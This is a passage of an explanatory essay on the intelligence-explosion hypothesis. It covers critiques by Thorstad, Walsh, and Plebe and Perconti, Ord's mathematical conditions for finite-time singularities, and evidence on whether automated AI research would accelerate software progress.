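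Thorstad examines Bostrom's argument in more detail. Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the quality-weighted design effort applied to it, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He suggests that recalcitrance could be low because engineers can speed up the first brain emulation, train a system on more data or buy better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough. An AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough to start an explosion. Thorstad replies that this only restates the hope that there will be one.

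Bostrom gets a finite-time singularity by assuming that an AI doubles in capability every 18 months while people apply constant effort. Each doubling adds more capability than the last, so each unit of improvement takes less effort. If the AI then begins to contribute to its own design, effort rises as well and growth explodes. Bostrom says that the doubling time roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold rather than staying constant, and that intelligence did not double whenever chip capacity did.

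The rise in effort matters less than it seems to. Chip density grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort needed to add one transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If capability means the number of transistors, most of Bostrom's result still holds. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, which in turn depends on how one measures intelligence.

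Some of Thorstad's critics defend a smaller claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly in ways that matter for safety. Both positions concede something to Thorstad. A claim of rapid progress needs less evidence than a claim of an increase of several orders of magnitude, but such progress might not amount to a break in human history.

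### Learning a task and improving the learner

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) offers several arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that don't rely on the history of research. He asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. It's also unclear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. A defender might answer that only people can design new forms of intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion.

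Walsh is right that nothing guarantees an intelligence explosion when AI reaches the human level. But that level is not arbitrary, because people have done most of the work of improving AI so far. When machines can do that work better or more cheaply, the amount of research no longer depends on the number of human researchers.

Another argument, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. People can learn chess or French, but they find it much harder to improve their general ability to learn. Similarly, deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had produced systems that recognised speech and images far better than before, but people, rather than those systems, had improved deep learning.

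AI systems have since begun to improve the process that produces them. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor discovered faster ways to do matrix multiplication, a basic operation in machine learning, for some small matrices. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which has Gemini language models write programs and keeps the ones that perform best. It sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, cutting the training time by about 1 percent. AI companies have also given AI agents a growing share of their research work. Walsh's distinction still matters, because speeding up a calculation does not improve the way a system learns.

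According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), every experiment designed to test for an intelligence explosion had produced modest gains for one or two rounds of improvement and then levelled off. These results count against the view that the systems of the time could start such an explosion on their own. They are weaker evidence about later systems, because Good predicted an explosion only after machines had surpassed their human designers.

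### The slowdown hypothesis

In "The Slowdown Hypothesis", a chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that the more closely researchers study intelligence, the more they find left to explain. Their example is vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered brain cells that respond to lines at particular angles, which made artificial vision seem within reach. Researchers later learned that these cells handle only a small, simple part of vision. Colour, motion, depth and face recognition each became a separate field.

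Plebe and Perconti model this by scoring each ability from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully intelligent performance, and adding up the shortfalls. Every score improves with time, but research on one ability often reveals another that nobody had worked on. In one run, research on 60 percent of abilities reveals a new one every five years, and the total shortfall keeps growing. When they assume that later discoveries are rarer and matter less, the shortfall stays roughly level for a century.

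Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that their model measures the shortfall only in abilities that researchers have begun to study, because nobody knows the full list. This is a weakness, because the measured shortfall can grow while the true one stays the same. Suppose that intelligence requires ten abilities, and that researchers know of two and have brought both to 0.9. The measured shortfall is 0.2. If they then discover three more abilities, it rises to 3.2, but the shortfall across all ten is 8.2 both before and after the discovery. The model is a good explanation of why forecasts of AI have often been too early, but it doesn't show that the list of abilities is endless.

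Some of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote that no artificial system could design new algorithms, but AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve have since done so. They also noted that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could hardly have held an ordinary conversation. Language models now hold such conversations, write programs and interpret pictures. One training method produced many of these abilities together, so developers did not have to understand each one separately first.

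Yudkowsky's printed reply to the chapter appeals to evolution. Evolution took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, to human beings than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. If each step towards intelligence were much harder than the last, it should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky says an explosion could be avoided only if returns fell sharply as soon as intelligence passed the human level. He adds that nobody has produced a realistic model that fits this history and has no explosion once machines design machines.

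The evolutionary record is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level, but it doesn't show how difficulty changes above that level. Evolution also improved brains without having to understand them, whereas Plebe and Perconti are writing about researchers who need that understanding. Much of the difference between modern people and their ancestors comes from accumulated knowledge. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no computers, so the history of technology doesn't isolate the effect of greater intelligence.

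### The experts of 2009

Many leading AI researchers shared these doubts. In 2008 and 2009, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, discussed the long-term future of AI, including at a meeting at Asilomar in California. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported that the panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely, to help establish how likely one was.

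The interim report mentions a rationale for the panel's confidence but does not set it out, so the main reason to trust that confidence is the members' expertise. Horvitz and Selman also wrote that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing. In a comment printed after the report, the engineer Itamar Arel said the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might come in the not-so-distant future. He named deep learning as a promising area, and it has since produced today's most capable AI systems. That removes one likely source of the panel's scepticism but does not show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

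Vinge also commented on the report and did not dispute the panel's doubts. He agreed that AI research is only part of a much larger human effort, and added that demand for better computing, communication and automation comes from almost every direction. He expected more and more people to join this effort, mostly for happy reasons. If he was right, AI researchers' doubts would do little to slow the effort.

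### Limits that more time would not remove

The case that no singularity will ever come requires an obstacle that more time won't remove. Scarcer ideas and slow factories might only delay superintelligence. Thorstad calculates that growth of 2 percent a year would raise intelligence a thousandfold in about 350 years. He considers that too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it would still produce superintelligence, and the difference might matter little to people living at the end of that period.

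A permanent ceiling would be a stronger obstacle. Walsh, like McDermott, points out that a machine whose gains keep halving could improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. How much this matters depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and the first improvement adds 0.5.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | After 10 gains | After 100 gains | Ceiling |
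| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 1.999 | Almost 2 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 4.3 | Almost 6 | 6 |
| 99 percent | 5.8 | 33 | 51 |
| 100 percent | 6 | 51 | None |

Gains that shrink by 1 percent each time have a ceiling of 51, which might be high enough for a singularity. The first ten of these gains are also hard to distinguish from gains that never shrink. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore rules out a singularity only if it also shows that the ceiling is low.

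Walsh finds another limit in the theory of computation. For some problems, the work grows so quickly that faster machines barely help. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, however fast it runs. Walsh acknowledges that AI often uses approximate methods, though he says these have limits too. But human brains probably face the same limits, and a superintelligence only has to do much better than people.

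Intelligence may also have a limit that nobody has discovered yet. Walsh compares this to Dunbar's number, an apparent limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human social groups. He sees no reason to think that people are close to a limit on intelligence, but also little reason to think that it must be far above them.

Walsh still expected machines to surpass people. In 2016 he predicted that they would do so in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, soon after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. He doubted only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow, and thought that people might have to program much of that intelligence themselves.

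## The conditions for runaway growth

Good expected growth to run away, and Walsh doubted it. Settling the question requires knowing how quickly AI research gets harder and, as a matter of mathematics, which combinations of facts would produce a runaway. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that growth reaching infinity at a definite date is harder to produce than recent economic models suggest, though growth that merely outpaces every exponential is much easier.

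### One equation, three kinds of growth

Suppose that A measures an AI system's capability and that the system does the research that raises A. The simplest equation for this feedback is dA/dt = kA^p. The left side is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how much the pace depends on the capability already reached. If p is 2, a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that other researchers use for the returns to research.)

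Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). There are three cases:

- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A never stops growing, but it grows more slowly than an exponential. With p = 0 it follows a straight line, and with p = ½ it eventually grows as the square of time.
- If p equals 1, the growth rate is always k, and A grows exponentially from its starting value A₀, as A₀e^(kt).
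- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. The solution is A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)). The expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at time t* = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k), and A becomes infinite.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes two years.

| Exponent p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
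| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Twice as long | 2,046 years | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | 150 years | Infinite |
| 1 | The same | 20 years | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 29 percent shorter | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 4 years | 4 years |

In this family of equations, all growth faster than exponential has a finite-time singularity. Other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without one, and nobody has shown that AI research must follow a power of A.

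### The blow-up condition

Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral converges to a finite number, A reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral equals 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given level is the logarithm of that level, which grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

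The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases. It rises faster than A, so the percentage growth rate keeps increasing and A overtakes every exponential. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. The time needed to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of the level's logarithm, which also grows without limit, although very slowly. A quantity that grows this way squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and squares every year, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten years it has more than a thousand digits, but it is finite on every date.

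Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had looked for this boundary by starting with an optimistic model and weakening it. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. For example, three inventions could halve the work a task needs, double the computation done by each circuit element, and double the number of elements on a chip, which together would make computers eight times as fast. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the equation above with p = 2.

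Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened the link, the singularity disappeared if computing power was only proportional to knowledge, but returned if computing power was proportional to the square of knowledge, as it would be if knowledge improved each computer and also increased the number of computers. He guessed that growth just too slow to produce a singularity would still be too fast for any computer to calculate, but by 2003 he had found ordinary formulas for it. Multiplying by a further logarithm turns the double exponential into a triple one, then a quadruple one, and none of them reaches infinity in finite time. Squaring the last logarithm brings the singularity back.

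Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the Singularity, expected a break in history but not a mathematical singularity, and he preferred the version without an infinity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said it was hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. His example was the internet, which does not become twice as valuable to him when its users double. If its value to each of n users grows as log n, its total value grows as n log n. Ord independently reached the same formula for a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows.

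Kurzweil's earlier equations, which also give a double exponential, assume that the resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, however much knowledge the world has. Sandberg saw no clear reason for this assumption, since new knowledge should make the economy richer and so help pay for more computers. With any feedback of that kind, the equations would instead have a finite-time singularity.

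A forecaster can apply the blow-up condition without knowing f exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same test, which mathematicians call the Osgood condition, to reason from bounds on growth. Capability reaches infinity if it always grows at least as fast as some curve that does. It stays finite if limits on, for instance, energy and communication keep it from ever growing faster than some curve that stays finite.

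### Jones's equation and the returns to research

Economists have an equation for research that is older than the current interest in AI. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that technology, A, improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the exponential growth seen in practice to exponential growth in the population and, with it, the number of researchers.

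AI changes the result because software can do the researchers' work. Suppose that AI systems can do AI research as well as people, and let A now measure how efficiently they use computing power. A data centre that can run 10,000 of them can run 20,000 once each needs half as much computation. Research labour is then compute times efficiency, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

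If the amount of compute, C, stays fixed, this is the original equation with p = 1 + λ − β. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as p being greater than 1.

That is the same as requiring the returns to research, r = λ/β, to be above 1. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency in Jones's equation eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, which is why r equals λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1.

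Because p = 1 + β(r − 1), r and p are always above 1 together, but the same r can give different values of p. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75, r is again 1.2 but p is 1.15. The growth rate then rises by 11 percent each time efficiency doubles, compared with 7 percent in the first case. The evidence on r is mixed, and even a clear measurement of it could show that growth accelerates without showing how quickly.

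The earlier calculation about computer chips has the same form, with a β of about 0.19. The value of p is about 1.8 in the fast case, where research doubles along with chip density, and about 0.95 in the slow case, where research rises by only 10 percent.

Ord points out that AI researchers in this model become cheaper, not more intelligent, and suggests calling the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But that holds only if AI can do all the research, because if people still have to do part of it, L does not double when efficiency does.

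Other feedback loops can add to this one. Sandberg describes a growth model in which new technology comes from existing technology and from capital, such as laboratories and machines. Each input might have diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.6, for example. But technology also increases production, which pays for more capital, so the exponents add up to 1.2 and growth explodes even with a constant population. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, derives a similar condition for an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others.

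### When improvements come in rounds

In the equations so far, every gain in capability immediately speeds up research, but real AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help design the next. Ord compares this to audio feedback with a microphone placed 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps. Those steps are too short for people to notice, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

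A singularity is impossible if growth happens in rounds of fixed length. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is explosive, but A stays finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity by the end of the first round, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

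A singularity is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time, the time that round n takes, and let ΔAₙ be the gain in that round. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without bound.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Without it, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and if the second condition fails, A stays below some ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

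A singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first round takes a year and the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. These add up without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, the rounds total about 1.6 years. The gains in A need not grow. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, as is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on.

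Neither condition can compensate for the other, so the theorem can be misleading about what people would experience. In the near term, a process without a singularity can be more worrying than one with a singularity. Ord contrasts two such processes, and we can compare them by assuming that in both, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and round n takes 1/n years. This process has no singularity, but after four rounds, or just over two years, A is a number with 620 digits. In the second, round n adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. This process has a singularity roughly a century after the start, but A is only about 3 after four rounds and about 460 a year before the singularity.

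### Solomonoff's loop with a floor

The simplified version of Solomonoff's model that Ord uses meets both conditions. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings are unaffected.

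| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years elapsed, no floor | Years elapsed, three-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

With the floor, the singularity disappears. The computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. The floor has a much smaller effect on when they reach a given speed. For example, they become a million times as fast in under eight years instead of under four.

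Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. Some of the loops that could improve AI take decades, such as developing a new way of printing chips. Others take months, such as finding a better training method, or seconds, such as changing a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

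Doubling times are easier to measure than generation times, but they can't replace them. Suppose that each round takes a year, and that the first multiplies A by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. It approaches zero, but the generation time stays at a year, so there is no singularity. Similarly, if A grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, it would grow about 300-fold in a year but never reach infinity. An observer who saw only the first three months might conclude that it would.

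Returns measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because both the blow-up condition and Ord's theorem depend on what happens at every later level. Stronger growth in one range can make up for weak growth in another. Ord counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether those returns are rising or falling, and at how much further generation times can shrink.

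### Infinity on one scale, 100 percent on another

The choice of scale can affect whether growth is accelerating, as it does with chess ratings, but it has much less effect on whether growth has a finite-time singularity. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Someone testing for a singularity therefore doesn't have to choose between A and its logarithm, which removes part of Thorstad's difficulty about how to measure intelligence. The difficulty remains for anyone who claims only that growth will be faster than exponential, since a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm doesn't.

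The same progress can reach infinity on one scale and stay finite on another, as in Ord's example of reliability. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 10 percent of its tasks, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system works between failures, which here can be counted in tasks.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure |
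| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 percent | 10 |
| 5 | 95 percent | 20 |
| 8 | 98 percent | 50 |
| 9 | 99 percent | 100 |
| 10 | 100 percent | Infinite |

The last column follows the p = 2 curve and reaches infinity in the tenth month. On the other scale, the same system improves at a constant rate until it gets everything right. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured.

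This is relevant to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It measures how long tasks can get, in the time a person would need to do them, before AI systems become too unreliable. A system with an infinite time horizon would perfectly complete tasks of the kind in METR's test, whatever their length. It might still be worse than people at creative work or at learning from few examples, and another system might do much harder tasks. Ord has a similar doubt about efficiency. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, so even unlimited computing power might not make them good at work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

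### Ceilings and phases

Ord doesn't know whether anyone in the field believes that capability will actually become infinite. Some economists have gone further and rejected any model in which knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists use it wherever it is accurate. A growth model could likewise be accurate for many doublings before a factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

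Sandberg gives an example from research on cities. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so their growth equation has an exponent above 1 and a finite-time singularity. The researchers who proposed the equation did not expect any city to reach the singularity. They thought a city would first run short of resources and start to collapse, unless an innovation relaxed that limit. Each innovation delays collapse for less time than the last, so the city has to innovate faster and faster.

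For AI, Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible design that falls far short of what other technologies could achieve. Training data may lack information that nobody has put into words. The first system in the series may also have limitations that stop the process early. An explosion could end at any of these ceilings, although writers sometimes assume that it would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. Two explosions could also end at different ceilings.

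Ord therefore thinks an explosion might plausibly go through phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster pace. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

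This sequence depends on each round multiplying capability by about the same factor, an assumption close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis and equally unproved. If each round only added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly in the third phase, and if the gains shrank quickly enough, that phase might never happen. The second phase is also hard to interpret while under way, because growth rates would be rising whether the process was about to settle at two or a thousand times the human pace.

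### A radical break without an infinity

*Against the singularity hypothesis* takes two marks of a singularity from Eden and colleagues, acceleration and discontinuity, and neither involves an infinity. History may already contain discontinuities without an infinity. Sandberg reports that Hanson modelled long-run estimates of world output as three periods of exponential growth, in which output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. This model fitted the data better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

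Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a true infinity, but he notes that today's computers are extremely far from the physical limits. Turning the planet into the best possible computer would be a finite change but would still produce a vastly different world. He adds that engineering problems might stop the process much sooner, with a less spectacular result.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, needed much less than that. In his model, the cost of computing initially halves every four years, and the halving time shortens as AI enlarges the community of computer scientists. The model reaches infinity at a date that depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy AI equal to the whole human community at the starting price, that happens after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Solomonoff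 took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely within the 11 years.

He suggested that a scientific community a hundred times as large might give people relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. His argument assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast, which Jones's λ puts in doubt. His timetable also depends on his equations staying accurate almost until the infinity, when the community would be doubling in weeks. With the middle budget, they give a tenfold increase only about 14 months before the infinity and a hundredfold increase about six weeks before it. If new computers took months to build, the hundredfold increase could still happen, but later.

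Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with a decade of ordinary progress each year, could be dangerous. A company three months behind the leader would in effect be two and a half years behind, which could encourage a winner-take-all race. AI safety research might speed up less than capabilities research, and public debate probably wouldn't speed up at all. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same concern, that people would have to deal with major problems much faster than human institutions are designed to.

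Whether a tenfold speed-up would amount to a singularity depends on what ten years of ordinary research would achieve and on how long the speed-up lasted. So someone can reject every model in which a quantity becomes infinite and still think a singularity likely, if they expect research to become fast enough, and the ceiling on progress to be high enough, for machines to become superintelligent. The exponent p needs to stay above 1 only until research reaches that pace. But a p above 1 would not be enough if progress met a low ceiling after a few doublings.

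## Whether AI research speeds itself up enough

If AI systems did all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stayed fixed, progress would accelerate if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency, meaning that the returns to research, r, were above 1. For a long time, the only evidence about r came from past human research. In 2026, outside evaluators examined a company whose researchers work with AI all day and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

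### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, they help make more chips, which eventually means building factories and the machines that go into them.

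The record for chip technology looks very favourable to acceleration. Under Moore's law, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which gives an r of about 5. But chipmakers also spent more and more on equipment, so research doesn't account for all of the progress. A new design also has to wait for a factory that can make it, so each round of improvement could take years even if the returns to research are high. Most of the dispute is about software, because a better program can run on chips that already exist.

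The loops also reinforce one another. If each doubling of research effort brought 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance, neither loop would accelerate alone. But the amount of research AI can do depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so together the loops would bring 1.2 further doublings of effort, and progress would accelerate. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model links of this kind between sectors in a 2026 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. An r below 1 for software would therefore not rule out an explosion, although one that relied on chips would be slower.

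### Estimates of r for software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that the software loop could keep accelerating without the other two, because the evidence on how quickly research improves algorithms suggests that the feedback might overcome diminishing returns. They rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who used Jones's equation. Their estimates give a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. The estimates are very uncertain, so values below 1 remain plausible.

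A hypothetical example shows why the uncertainty is hard to reduce. A laboratory doubles its research staff every year, and each year its software needs a third as much computation to do the same work. That threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings in efficiency from one doubling of staff, so r seems to be about 1.6. But the laboratory also quadruples its computing power for experiments each year. If staff and experiments matter equally, research effort grows about 2.8-fold a year, or 1.5 doublings, and r is 1.06. If the true gain in efficiency was 2.5-fold instead of threefold, r is 0.88.

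Real estimates face the same difficulties with worse data. Companies rarely publish how many people or how much computing power went into an improvement, so outsiders have to infer research effort from indirect measures. Efficiency is also hard to measure. Some new algorithms might help only large models, and while models were growing, the benefits of those algorithms would look like pure software progress. With a fixed supply of chips, models could not grow in the same way, so part of that progress would not recur.

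I would not be surprised if r turned out to be above or below 1, nor should anyone relying only on these estimates be.

### AI researchers do not supply chips

Many critics of the software loop accept that AI could supply huge numbers of researchers, but doubt that there would be enough computing power to test their ideas. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers think of the ideas and write the code, but testing them takes computing power. Running more AI researchers on the same chips doesn't add computing power, and may leave less for testing.

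Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. More labour always helps in this equation because researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about each one. If they can't, extra labour soon stops mattering. The table compares Greenblatt's equation with one in which the pace is 1/(0.55/labour + 0.45). Small increases in labour have the same effect in both.

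| Research labour | Pace if labour can partly replace experiments | Pace if it mostly can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 2.2 |

The columns differ in the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the middle column and 0.5 in the last. The same elasticity determines whether growth explodes in Nordhaus's model of the economy. The columns' values differ by less than a factor of two at ten times the labour, but by a factor of 20 at a thousand times, so evidence from modest increases in labour can't show what very large increases would do.

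The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that improved algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality.

Progress could slow down or accelerate depending on whether efficiency gains increase only labour or experiments as well. Suppose that ideas get harder to find at a rate of β = 0.7. If the gains increase only labour, r is 0.55/0.7, or about 0.8, and progress slows down. If they increase labour and experiments by the same factor, r is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and progress accelerates.

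The reply works best for small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from a small model, each gain in efficiency lets them run more tests. But some ideas may work in small models and fail in large ones. To test those, researchers need runs that each use, say, a hundredth of their chips for a month. If the supply of chips is fixed, they can do only a hundred such runs at a time, however good the software becomes. So the objection is strongest if progress depends on testing ideas at nearly full scale.

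Researchers could also get more information from each run by choosing experiments better and stopping unpromising ones early. Computing power has not always been what limited them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher at the AI company Anthropic said colleagues had once left some experiments undone because coding an idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now tried many more. This is evidence that labour was in short supply in the recent past, but it is also what one would expect to see shortly before computing power ran short.

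### Training takes months

A second objection is that training an AI system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. An improvement to the training method does not help with research until someone has trained a system that uses it. However quickly the AI systems doing the research think, they would have to wait for their successors to finish training.

Better software can also shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes three months, and researchers then make training four times as efficient. They could use the whole gain to train a more capable model in the same three months. Or they could use a factor of two for capability and the other factor of two to finish in six weeks. If they made the second choice with each new fourfold gain, runs would take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and so on, and any number of them would fit into six months. Each generation would be a smaller improvement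 than it could have been, but it would arrive sooner.

People would still have to test and install each model, but progress could be very rapid even if each generation took at least a few weeks. As in Solomonoff's loop, that minimum would rule out only a literal infinity. Developers can also make some improvements without a new model, by training an existing one further or giving it better tools. The time needed for retraining is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that takes a few years. The shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious objection, because it could keep r below 1 at any speed.

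### Surveys and lines of code

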